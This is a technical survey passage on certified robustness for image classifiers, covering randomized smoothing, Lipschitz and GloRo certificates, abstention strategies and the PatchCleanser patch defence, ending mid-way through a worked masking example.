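# What certified image classifiers should do with inputs they cannot certify

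## What a certificate covers and what it means for an input to be uncertified

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Someone who knows how the network works can alter an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues discovered this effect independently. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after that discovery, one defence after another worked against known attacks but weakened against stronger ones.

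Certified defences are meant to break that loop. For some images, they provide a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the classifier's answer. In practice, there are always other images without such a proof, and the system still has to handle them. Its sensible options depend on exactly what the proof covers.

### Two kinds of attack

In one kind of attack, the attacker may change every pixel but must keep the total change within a small radius. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) lists three ways to measure that change: the sum of all the pixel changes, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single pixel. Under the Euclidean measure, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

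The patch attacker, by contrast, can change pixels to anything but only inside one region, which models a printed sticker on a road sign. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) mostly studies a single square patch that covers up to 3% of the pixels and that the attacker can place anywhere in the image. On a standard 224 by 224 image, a 2% patch is about 32 pixels on a side.

Either way, the defender assumes a perturbation set A(x), which contains the image x and every image an attacker can make from it. Both lines of work let the attacker know the network's parameters and the design of the defence, so the proofs do not depend on keeping these secret.

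### Constant is not the same as correct

Let f be the complete defence, with whatever voting or masking it wraps around the network. A certificate for x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats the certificate as a sound yes-or-no test, meaning that a "yes" guarantees the label is constant over the set. A "no" means only that the test did not establish constancy. A sound test is also complete if it returns "yes" whenever the label is constant, but most practical tests are not complete.

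The simplest certificate to compute uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's class scores can change as the image changes. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, no change to the image of Euclidean size up to m/(√2·L) can alter the label (Brau et al.). With L = 1 and m = 0.8, the certified radius is about 0.57, so the certificate covers an attacker who can change the image by up to 0.5 but not one who can change it by up to 0.6.

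That calculation does not use the image's true label. If the network classifies a panda as a gibbon with a lead of 0.8, the radius is still 0.57, and the certificate proves that the network will keep making the same mistake under every attack within that radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the moment of use, and that no current method comes close to this.

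### Why a proof attempt fails

Sometimes A(x) contains an image that the classifier labels differently from x, so an attack can change the label and no sound method could certify x. For patches this can be unavoidable, because a patch may cover the object that the label describes.

Sometimes the label is constant but the proof method is too loose to show it. For example, Lipschitz certificates depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is unknown for an ordinary trained network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an estimate with little computation, but the result is usually far too large. If the estimate in the example above were 10 instead of 1, the certified radius would shrink from 0.57 to 0.057 with no change to the network. Exact methods avoid this, but exact verification is NP-complete and takes too much computation for networks of ordinary size. Li and colleagues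 add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would.

The remaining reason an input can be uncertified is that randomized smoothing took too few samples. This defence makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, has the network label them, and returns the most common label. If the network gives a noisy copy the top label with probability p greater than one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defence estimates it from the samples, and the proof has to use a cautious lower bound on p.

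If σ = 0.5 and the network classifies every noisy copy as "panda", 100 copies give a lower bound of 0.933 on p at 99.9% confidence, and so a radius of 0.75. A thousand copies give a lower bound of 0.993 and a radius of 1.23. If an attacker can perturb the image by a distance of up to 1.0, the same image on the same network is therefore uncertified with 100 copies but certified with 1,000. Each copy requires a full run of the network, and Zargarbashi and colleagues give 2,000 runs per image as typical, so it is tempting to use fewer.

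When certification fails, the defender generally cannot see why. A missing certificate therefore does not show that an input was attacked or that its label is wrong. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of test images correctly but was both correct and certified on only 49%. For PatchCleanser, a defence that recovers labels by masking parts of the image, the corresponding figures were 83.9% and 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. In both cases, around a fifth of all the images had a correct label but no certificate.

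### Four outcomes

The following invented tally sorts 100 unattacked test images by whether each is certified and whether its label is right.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Uncertified | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defence labels correctly, here 82%. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies, here 60%. Under the worst attack within the assumed set, accuracy is between these two figures. No attack in that set can make the defence mislabel the certified 60%, but one might make it mislabel some or all of the 22% that it labels correctly without certifying.

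Papers usually report those two figures, which are not enough to work out the 4. Subtraction gives the 22 and the 18, but not how the 18 wrong labels split between certified and uncertified. A user told to trust certified labels needs that split. In the tally, 4 of 64 certified labels are wrong, about 6%. Real systems can do much worse. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a smoothed ImageNet classifier that certifies 70.06% of images at a radius of 0.14, with a certified accuracy of 56.08%. About 14% of images are therefore certified and wrong, which is about a fifth of all certified images.

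### Certifying a test set and certifying an arriving image

All of these percentages come from tests on labelled images before anyone uses the system. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls this offline certification. It estimates how robust the system will be on future images, provided that they resemble the test set. An attacker can make them differ, for example by planting a backdoor during training that leaves the test figures unchanged, then adding the trigger to images once the system is in use.

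A test-set certificate is also unsuited to run-time use because it starts from a clean image and covers everything an attacker could make of it. A deployed system cannot determine whether the image it receives is clean. PatchCleanser's certification procedure also needs the true label, so Xiang and colleagues disclaim any guarantee for individual images in the wild. When the system runs that way, each output is uncertified because nobody attempted a proof, even if the original image would have been among the certified 62.1%.

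The alternative is to run the proof on each image as it arrives. This produces a received-image certificate, which needs no true label because it checks only that the defence's answer is constant around the received image. Such a certificate may at first seem to protect the wrong image, since an attacker may already have altered the one received.

The way out is a symmetry. Let z be the received image and x the unknown original.

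1. By assumption the attacker stayed within the set, so z is in A(x).
2. Then x is in A(z). If z is within distance 0.5 of x, x is within distance 0.5 of z. If z differs from x only inside one patch, then pasting the original pixels back into that patch turns z into x, and that is itself a one-patch change.
3. The certificate on z proves that f is constant over A(z).
4. Since x is in A(z), f(z) = f(x).

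So the classifier gives the received image the same label it would have given the original, even though the defender never had the original. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, already relied on this reasoning for small perturbations. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, spelled it out for patches, for models that label every pixel instead of the whole image. If undoing the attacker's change takes a different kind of change, the proof has to cover the reverse change. In an example from text by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the defender must certify against deletions if the attacker inserts words.

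A run-time certificate shows that any manipulation of the input made no difference to the label. Lorenz and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, which is slightly too strong, because someone may well have done so.

The argument assumes that the attack stayed within the bound and that the defence classified the original image correctly. Either assumption can fail. An attacker with a larger budget can push an image so far into a wrong class's region that the label is again constant and the defence certifies it. If f(x) is wrong, the argument proves that f(z) is wrong in the same way. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that attackers can exploit this second case, since the wrong label comes with a genuine certificate.

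Certified accuracy on a test set overstates how many attacked images will be certified on arrival. Suppose the label of x is constant out to a distance of 0.7, and the attack budget is 0.5. On the test set, x counts as certified. If an attacker moves it 0.5 towards the boundary, the received image is only 0.2 from the boundary, so it fails the run-time check even though its label is still right. To guarantee that every attacked version of x will pass, the label must be constant out to twice the budget or, for patches, under two independent patches.

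The symmetry argument also does not apply to detection defences, which guarantee a warning when an attack succeeds rather than a correct label. As Yatsura and colleagues explain, this guarantee links a check on the original image to a check on the attacked image. At run time, the defender can perform only one of these checks.

### How masks make patch proofs possible

No defender can try every patch, because a 32 by 32 square can be filled in an astronomical number of ways and placed in tens of thousands of positions. Many patch defences avoid this search by blanking out parts of the image.

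Suppose x′ is an attacked version of x that differs from it only inside some region P. Masking both images with the same rectangle, one that covers all of P, removes every pixel where they differ. The masked copies are identical, so the network must give them the same label. This holds whatever the attacker put in the patch and however well the attacker understood the network.

The defender does not know where P is, so they need a covering mask set, which is a collection of masks such that any allowed patch lies entirely inside at least one of them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional "image" of six pixels and a patch of two. Five masks two pixels wide, starting at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, cover every possible patch. Three masks three pixels wide, starting at 0, 2 and 3, also cover every patch. In general, masks starting s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1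 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p.

In two dimensions, larger masks greatly reduce the number needed. Covering every 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image takes 37,249 masks if the masks are no bigger than the patch. If the defender allows six positions along each axis, the rule gives 36 masks, each 64 by 64. But each mask now hides four times the area of the patch, so the network is more likely to misclassify what is left of the image.

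A covering set of masks guarantees that at least one masked copy of any attacked image is free of the attack, though the defender does not know which one. Suppose all the masked copies of the original get the label "dog". Then at least one masked copy of every attacked version also gets "dog", and if the attack has changed the unmasked image's label to "cat", the disagreement reveals the attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe almost all effective certified detection defences as variations on this idea in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. Recovering the right label requires a stricter condition, and PatchCleanser certifies a test image only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

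An image can fail that test without being vulnerable to any real patch. Two 64 by 64 masks may together hide the dog's head and most of its body, which no 32 by 32 patch could do. This is how the second reason above, a loose proof method, usually arises for patches.

### Four responses to an uncertified input

A defence can still return a label for an input it cannot certify. PatchCleanser does so by design, using the majority vote among the masked copies when its other rules do not determine a label. A label that no guarantee covers is called a fallback label, and the output is called silent if the defence returns that label without a warning.

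The classifier can abstain, which means returning no class. Zargarbashi and colleagues treat this as the standard way to use a certificate, where the classifier's label is used if the check on the received image succeeds and the classifier abstains otherwise. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker may then be able to force abstention every time, which would be serious in a driverless car.

A third option is to return the label with a warning that someone may have attacked the image. Downstream users then treat labels without a warning as usable, so the main figure to track is the error rate among those labels.

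The system can also hand the image to a fallback procedure, such as a second model, a person or a safe stop, often after abstaining or issuing a warning. For example, *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions both discarding an image that triggers a warning and passing it, with the warning, to a fallback task.

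## Abstention in defences against small perturbations

In randomized smoothing, a network votes on the label of an image x by classifying many noisy copies of it. Let g(x) be the label that would win if the network voted on infinitely many copies. The proof is about g, but a real system has only a sample of the votes, so a close vote can leave g(x) in doubt. Cohen and colleagues' two procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY, abstain when this happens.

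### When smoothing abstains

PREDICT only looks for the label g(x):

1. Add noise to n copies of the image and have the network label each one.
2. Count the votes for the two leading classes, n_A and n_B.
3. Compute how often a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least this uneven.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) in at most one of every thousand runs on average. However, g(x) can itself be the wrong label for the image.

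CERTIFY also looks for a radius:

1. Label a first batch of noisy copies (100 in the experiments) and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Label a fresh batch of n copies and count the candidate's votes, k.
3. Compute p, a lower bound on the candidate's true share of the votes. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound: if the true share were exactly p, then k or more votes would turn up with probability α.
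4. If p is greater than one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

The second batch has to be fresh, because using the same votes to pick the candidate and estimate its share would overestimate the share of a class that led by luck.

The radius formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose the network gives the candidate label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker then moves x by a distance d. Of all the networks with that share, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls to

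Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p keeps at least that share. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and the classifier labels 540 of 1,000 noisy copies "panda". The lower bound on panda's share is about 0.49, which is below one half, so CERTIFY abstains. With 10,000 copies and the same observed share of 54%, the bound is about 0.525, and CERTIFY returns "panda" with a radius of about 0.03. At that share, the bound passes one half at around 1,500 copies, and even unlimited copies would give a radius of only 0.05.

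PREDICT can answer where CERTIFY abstains. With 540 votes for "panda" and 460 for "gibbon", a fair coin would give a split that uneven about 1.2% of the time, which is more than α, so PREDICT abstains too. If "gibbon" gets only 200 votes and the other 260 scatter over many classes, PREDICT returns "panda" but CERTIFY still abstains, because it counts every vote against the candidate as a vote for one rival. For a class with a 40% share and a runner-up with 10%, CERTIFY will almost always abstain, however many copies it uses. A more general form of the theorem,

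R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

uses the runner-up's own share p_B and would give this image a radius of 0.26. Cohen and colleagues accepted the loss because, in practice, the votes against the leading class mostly went to a single runner-up.

The error rate α applies to one run, so an operator who samples again after an abstention can exceed it. Ten attempts at α = 0.001 can raise the chance of a false certificate to nearly 1%. To keep the stated error rate, the operator has to fix the number of copies in advance or divide α among the planned attempts.

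### What more votes buy

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and three sample sizes.

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, adding 4 points of correct labels and 7 points of wrong ones. Close votes therefore tend to occur on images that the classifier gets wrong, but abstaining on them is a weak filter, since about 26% of the labels that PREDICT returned with 100 copies were still wrong. The extra copies also raised the time per image from 0.15 seconds to 15.

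These rates depend on both the network and the sample size, since a network that usually gives noisy copies of an image the same label produces few close votes. Much of the later work aims to improve that consistency. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, list adversarial training, training for consistent answers under noise, ensembles, and a diffusion model that removes noise before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. They also change the sampling, which tightens the bounds on the vote shares and therefore gives larger radii.

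Smoothed classifiers still abstain when votes are close. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing in the style of Cohen and colleagues to a classifier of medical records. At σ = 1.0, the heaviest noise they tried, the classifier abstained on 8.12% of records with 1,000 samples and on 3.63% with 5,000. At σ = 0.1, it abstained on less than 0.1% with either sample size. The larger sample also raised accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 81.95% to 84.21%, so some of the abstentions became correct answers.

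### An answer with too small a radius

CERTIFY abstains only when it cannot certify any positive radius. In the example with 10,000 copies, it returned "panda" with a radius R of 0.03. If the attacker can move the image by 0.25, that label is not certified against the attack, even though CERTIFY did not abstain. The operator needs a further rule, such as "answer only if R is at least 0.25", which can reject far more images than CERTIFY does.

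On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 77% of test images correctly with a positive radius, and 42% with a radius above 0.5. No image could reach a radius of 1.0, because even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 0.95 at that noise level. An operator who required 1.0 from this classifier would have to reject every image. Heavier noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.5, 22% of images were classified correctly with a radius above 1.0, but only 66% were classified correctly with any positive radius.

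PREDICT computes no radius, so every label it returns is uncertified at run time. It can also abstain on an attacked image whose original has a large certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the original has a certified radius of 0.5, which corresponds to a vote share of 84%. By the formula above, an attack of size 0.45 can lower that share to 54%. The winning label is still the same, but with 1,000 copies the vote is now close enough for PREDICT to abstain. An attacker can therefore force abstentions. Within the certified radius, a deployed smoothed classifier is guaranteed only to return the original label or abstain.

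### A reject class computed from the margin

Some defences build abstention into the network instead of relying on sampling. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an extra output for a reject class to an ordinary classifier and call the result a GloRo Net. Its reject score comes from the Lipschitz constants of the class scores.

Let y_i be the score of class i, K_i an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and j the class with the highest score. For protection up to distance ε, the reject score is

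y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε].

The network calculates a reject score, y_⊥, by taking each rival class's score and adding the most it could rise and the most the leading class's score could fall within distance ε. The largest total is y_⊥, and the network abstains if y_⊥ is higher than every class's score. Suppose "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 2.0, and all other classes score far lower. Suppose also that the cat and dog scores can each change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For ε = 0.4, the reject score is 2.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8, so the network returns "cat". For ε = 0.6, the reject score is 3.2, so the network abstains.

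Leino and colleagues prove that whenever a GloRo Net returns a class, the underlying classifier gives that same class to every image within ε of the input, so every returned label is certified. The check has no sampling error. It also adds almost no computation, because the Lipschitz bounds are the same for every image and the operator can compute them once. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

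The bounds are only useful if training keeps them small. The global bound for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network was above ten million, so with a reject class it would have rejected essentially every image. Leino and colleagues include the reject class during training but never label it as the correct answer. This penalises every rejection, and the network learns scores that change slowly as the input changes. The bound for their CIFAR-10 network was about 16.

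That network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly when it had to answer every time. With the reject class active for a Euclidean distance of 0.14, it was correct on 58.4%. It therefore rejected 18.6% of all images even though the underlying classifier labelled them correctly. A standard attack, which searches for a harmful change by following the network's gradients, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. For about 11% of the images, then, the attack found no harmful change, but the network could not certify that none existed. A stronger attack might succeed on some of these, while for the others the Lipschitz bound is too loose.

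The right ε depends on what the operator wants to guarantee. Two images to which a GloRo Net gives different labels are always more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels. An operator who expects attacks of up to 0.5 can therefore set ε to 0.25, and no such attack will turn one returned label into another. However, an attacker could still take an original that the network would have rejected and move it by 0.5 into a region where the network returns a wrong label. Setting ε to the full 0.5 protects these images too, because any label returned for the attacked image is then also the underlying classifier's label for the original, but it makes the network reject more inputs.

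### Correct or rejected

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, also add an abstain class, but the network learns its score, as it does for any other class. They prove a different property too. For an original image x with true label y, every image in the perturbation set must get either y or an abstention.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write this as a condition on the scores. With s_y for the score of the true label, s_a for that of the abstain class and s_k for that of a wrong class k, the condition is

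max(s_y(x′), s_a(x′)) ≥ s_k(x′) for every x′ in A(x) and every k ≠ y.

Suppose a stop sign scores 2.0 for "stop", 1.0 for "speed limit" and 0 for the abstain class, and the worst attack changes these scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8. "Speed limit" now scores higher than "stop", so the classifier's label is not constant and an ordinary certificate is impossible. But the abstain class scores higher than both, so the correct-or-reject condition still holds for that attack.

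Sheikholeslami and colleagues use interval bound propagation to check the condition for all attacks at once. This method starts with the range of values each pixel can take under attack, then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take. During training, the loss on an attacked image is low if the network either labels it correctly or abstains. Separate terms in the loss reward correct labels on clean images and correct labels under attack.

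Checking the guarantee requires the true label, which a deployed system does not have for an arriving image. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, the provable error was 63.63%, so the guarantee covered about 36% of test images. A user who receives a label cannot tell whether the guarantee covers the original image. If it does not, an attack may produce a wrong label with no abstention. In a GloRo Net, by contrast, a returned label is evidence that the proof succeeded.

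A network can also meet the correct-or-reject condition by abstaining on everything. *Playing it Safe* (2019), which tested classifiers with attacks instead of proofs, found a milder form of this problem. Its classifiers could reach an arbitrarily low error under attack if they abstained on enough clean images. Reports on a correct-or-reject defence therefore need to include its results on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network above had a clean error of 55.6%. A version trained for changes of up to 16 steps had a clean error of 66.37% and a provable error of 67.92%, so it labelled only a third of clean images correctly, though almost all of those were protected.

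Baharlouei and colleagues found that one abstain class is often too few, because a single score may not be able to mark out a region that contains all the attacked versions of an image. Using several abstain classes raised the provable accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. However, a small network on CIFAR-10 did best with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one, because several of the ten caught the same attacks. Adding a term to the training loss that penalises unused abstain classes mostly fixed this problem.

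### How much robustness abstention can buy

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time does not matter, allowing a defence to reject attacked images instead of labelling them correctly lets it withstand attacks at most twice as large. A defence that may abstain succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for each attacked version, either gives the correct label or abstains. Abstaining on a clean image counts as an error, so a defence cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

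Suppose a defence with abstention succeeds on some share of images against attacks of size ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never abstains and that succeeds on at least the same share against attacks of size ε/2:

1. Give the received image z to the defence. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it does not reject, and use the label of that image.

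To see why this works, let x be the clean original, which is at most ε/2 from z. The search always finds an image, because x is within range and the defence labels it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and therefore at most ε from x. Within ε of x, the defence either abstains or labels correctly. It did not abstain on the image found, so its label for that image is correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x can be modified to return no wrong labels within ε of x, by having it abstain whenever some image within ε/2 of its input gets a different label. If the modified classifier returned a wrong label for an image z within ε of x, the original would have to give that label to every image within ε/2 of z, including the one halfway between z and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the original is correct, so this cannot happen.

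Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The result can be used to check claims about detection defences, but it does not provide a usable classifier, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a real neural network. Tramèr examined 14 published detection defences that came without proofs, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For one defence, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and later attacks broke several of them.

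Certified defences closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was correct and certified on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel. The correct-or-reject network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37%, by Tramèr's count, for changes of up to 8 steps. The corresponding figures were 33% for the classifier at 8 steps and 32% for the correct-or-reject network at 16 steps.

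This means an operator can get a correct-or-reject guarantee from an ordinary certificate by abstaining whenever the received image fails the check. Wong and Kolter already described their certificate as a detector that catches every adversarial example but may also flag clean images. By the same reasoning, the GloRo Net that certifies 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.14 either labels those images correctly or abstains under every attack of up to 0.28.

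A learned abstain class mainly helps on clean images. The network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues classified about 44% of clean images correctly, while the classifier with 39% certified accuracy would get only 39% right if it abstained whenever its certificate failed. But the network's labels come without a certificate, so a user who needs to know which labels to trust may still prefer the simpler design of abstaining when certification fails.

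Tramèr considers the reduction less meaningful for certified defences than for the others. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by trying every image in the perturbation set, so a slow method beating the fast ones would not be surprising. The close match in the numbers applies to the methods of the time and does not limit future ones. The proof also does not extend to adversarial patches, because it requires a distance in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of patch size lacks this property, since two small patches in opposite corners do not fit inside one patch of twice the size.

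### Uncertainty as a separate vote

Däubener and colleagues let randomized smoothing also abstain when the network is uncertain. Most networks produce a probability for each class along with the label, so a system can refuse to answer if, for example, the highest probability is too low. On its own this rule offers no protection, since an attacker who knows it can look for a wrong label with high confidence. Däubener and colleagues apply the rule to the noisy copies and derive two guarantees, each with its own radius. Within the first radius, the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low. Within the second, the output is either the same label or "uncertain", so if the original label was right, no attack can produce a wrong label with high confidence.

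The theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows why the two radii differ. Let σ = 0.5, and suppose that 60% of noisy copies are confident votes for "panda", 10% are confident votes for "gibbon" and 30% are uncertain. For the answer to stay "panda", its votes must outnumber the uncertain ones, which the theorem guarantees up to a distance of 0.19. To rule out "gibbon", the "panda" votes need only outnumber the "gibbon" votes, which the theorem guarantees up to 0.38. An ordinary smoothed classifier must assign the uncertain copies to some class. If it splits them evenly between "panda" and "gibbon", "panda" leads by 75% to 25% and the radius is 0.34.

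In this example, the option to abstain extends the radius of protection against a wrong answer from 0.34 to 0.38, but an attacker can force an abstention beyond 0.19. On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues found that the radius within which a classifier either keeps its label or abstains was up to 20.93% larger than the ordinary one. This gain is much smaller than the doubling in Tramèr's theorem, but the method requires no retraining. An operator should choose the radius according to which failure matters. If an abstention stops a production line, the operator should report the smaller radius, within which the system keeps answering.

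### Coarser answers

When the vote splits between similar classes, a system can give a less specific answer instead of none. Suppose the network labels 45% of noisy copies "husky", 45% "malamute" and 10% something other than a dog. No breed has a majority, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain. But the theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so the operator can merge all the breeds into "dog" before counting. "Dog" then has 90% of the votes and, with σ = 0.5 and enough copies, a radius of about 0.64.

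Smoothing can also certify a set of labels, such as "husky or malamute". Däubener and colleagues mention an extension that certifies that the prediction stays among the top k classes. If the votes decide which classes to merge, the system should use the first batch of votes to choose the group and the second to measure the group's share, as CERTIFY does for a single class.

Whether a coarser answer helps depends on what it is used for. "Dog" may be enough for a photo search. But if a driverless car's classifier identifies a sign only as some kind of speed limit, the answer doesn't specify how fast the car may go, so it is hardly better than an abstention.

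### When hidden abstentions overstate a guarantee

An operator may prefer not to show abstentions, and Jin and colleagues' work on privacy is useful for testing how this affects a guarantee. If a classifier gives the same label to every input within a radius R, the label cannot reveal which of those inputs the user submitted. In their game, an observer picks a second input within R of the user's, a coin toss decides which of the two the classifier labels, and the observer guesses from the label which one it was. If the certificate fails with probability at most α, the observer guesses correctly with probability at most 50% plus α/2.

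For a smoothed classifier, that theorem holds for g, the class that wins the vote among infinitely many noisy copies, but it does not cover a deployed system that visibly abstains. Such a system releases the output of a sampling procedure, and it may abstain more often on one input than on the other. In the earlier example, the original has a vote share of 84% and the nearby image, 0.45 away, has a share of 54%. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, CERTIFY almost never abstains on the original but abstains on the other image roughly 73% of the time. An observer who guesses "the other image" after every abstention and "the original" otherwise will be right about 86% of the time, while the theorem's limit is 50.05%.

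The operator could hide the abstentions by always returning the leading class. For these two images, that would nearly stop the leak, since the leading class is almost always the same. But users could not tell the fallback labels from certified ones, and describing the system as certified would overstate its guarantee on every input where CERTIFY would have abstained. At the heaviest noise, CERTIFY abstained on 8.12% of the records that Jin and colleagues tested with 1,000 samples. The median radius they report for that setting, 13.10, does not show the problem, because a median is unaffected by how small the lowest 8% of values are. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers promote certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues count the expectations that users attach to "guaranteed" robustness as a security risk in its own right.

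Leaving abstentions out of the accuracy figure raises it. In the ImageNet test with 100 noisy copies of each image, PREDICT was correct on 65% of all images but on 74% of those it answered. An operator who quotes the 74% should also report the 12% abstention rate and say that none of these answers came with a certified radius.

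## The labels that patch-recovery defences return without a guarantee

A recovery defence against patches tries to return the label that the image would have received without the patch. The best-known ones return a label for every image, although their proofs cover only some images, and the label has the same form either way. PatchCleanser and the defences that recover labels by voting work this way.

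### Double masking

PatchCleanser needs an ordinary classifier and a covering mask set, which by default has 36 masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch. Xiang and colleagues look for a label in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own and have the network label the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, return that label (the agreed exit).
2. Otherwise, find the most common label, and call every mask whose copy got a different label a dissenter. Keep a dissenter in place and add each of the 36 masks on top of it in turn. If all these two-mask copies get the same label, return it (the confirmed exit). If not, discard the dissenter and try the next.
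3. If no dissenter passes, return the most common label from the first round (the default exit).

If the first mask hides the patch, adding a second mask should not change the label, but if the first mask misses the patch, the label should change when a second mask hides it. Agreement in the second round therefore suggests that the dissenting mask hid the patch. Any two dissenting masks that pass this test must have the same label, because the copy with both masks applied belongs to both second rounds. The order in which the defence tries them therefore does not affect the result.

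PatchCleanser runs the network 36 times on an image if all the masked copies get the same label. Each copy whose label differs from the majority adds another 36 runs, up to a total of 1,296. On clean ImageNet images, PatchCleanser took about 670 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the same network without the defence.

### The two-mask condition

Let F be the network, M the mask set, x a clean image with true label y, and x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁ the image with masks m₀ and m₁ applied. The image has two-mask correctness if

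F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition also covers images with only one mask applied. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, PatchCleanser returns y for every image that an attacker can make from x with one allowed patch.

For the proof, let x′ be an attacked version of x, and let h be a mask that hides the patch. Applying h makes x and x′ identical, so any copy of x′ whose masks include h gets the label y.

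- At the agreed exit, all the one-mask copies have the same label. The copy under h is among them and has the label y, so the defence returns y.
- At the confirmed exit, some dissenter's two-mask copies all have the same label. One of them has h as its second mask and therefore has the label y, so the defence again returns y.
- At the default exit, the defence returns the most common label from the first round. If that label were not y, h would be a dissenter. All of its two-mask copies include h and have the label y, so h would have passed, and the defence would have stopped at the confirmed exit. The most common label must therefore be y.

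To certify a test image, the defender checks all 666 distinct pairs of masks. Because this check needs the clean image and its true label, it cannot certify the images that a deployed system receives. Later work has the same limit. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which extends patch defences to images with several labels, describes the certification procedure as "only used for evaluation".

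### How a wrong label gets out

Suppose the set has four masks, A to D, and the attacker puts the patch where only A hides it. The clean image shows a dog, and the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks except A and C, which together hide so much of the dog that the network outputs "fox". The attacker designs the patch so that the network outputs "cat" when B, C or D is applied alone.

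| Masks applied | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| A | dog | dog |
| B | dog | cat |
| C | dog | cat |
| D | dog | cat |
| A and B | dog | dog |
| A and C | fox | fox |
| A and D | dog | dog |

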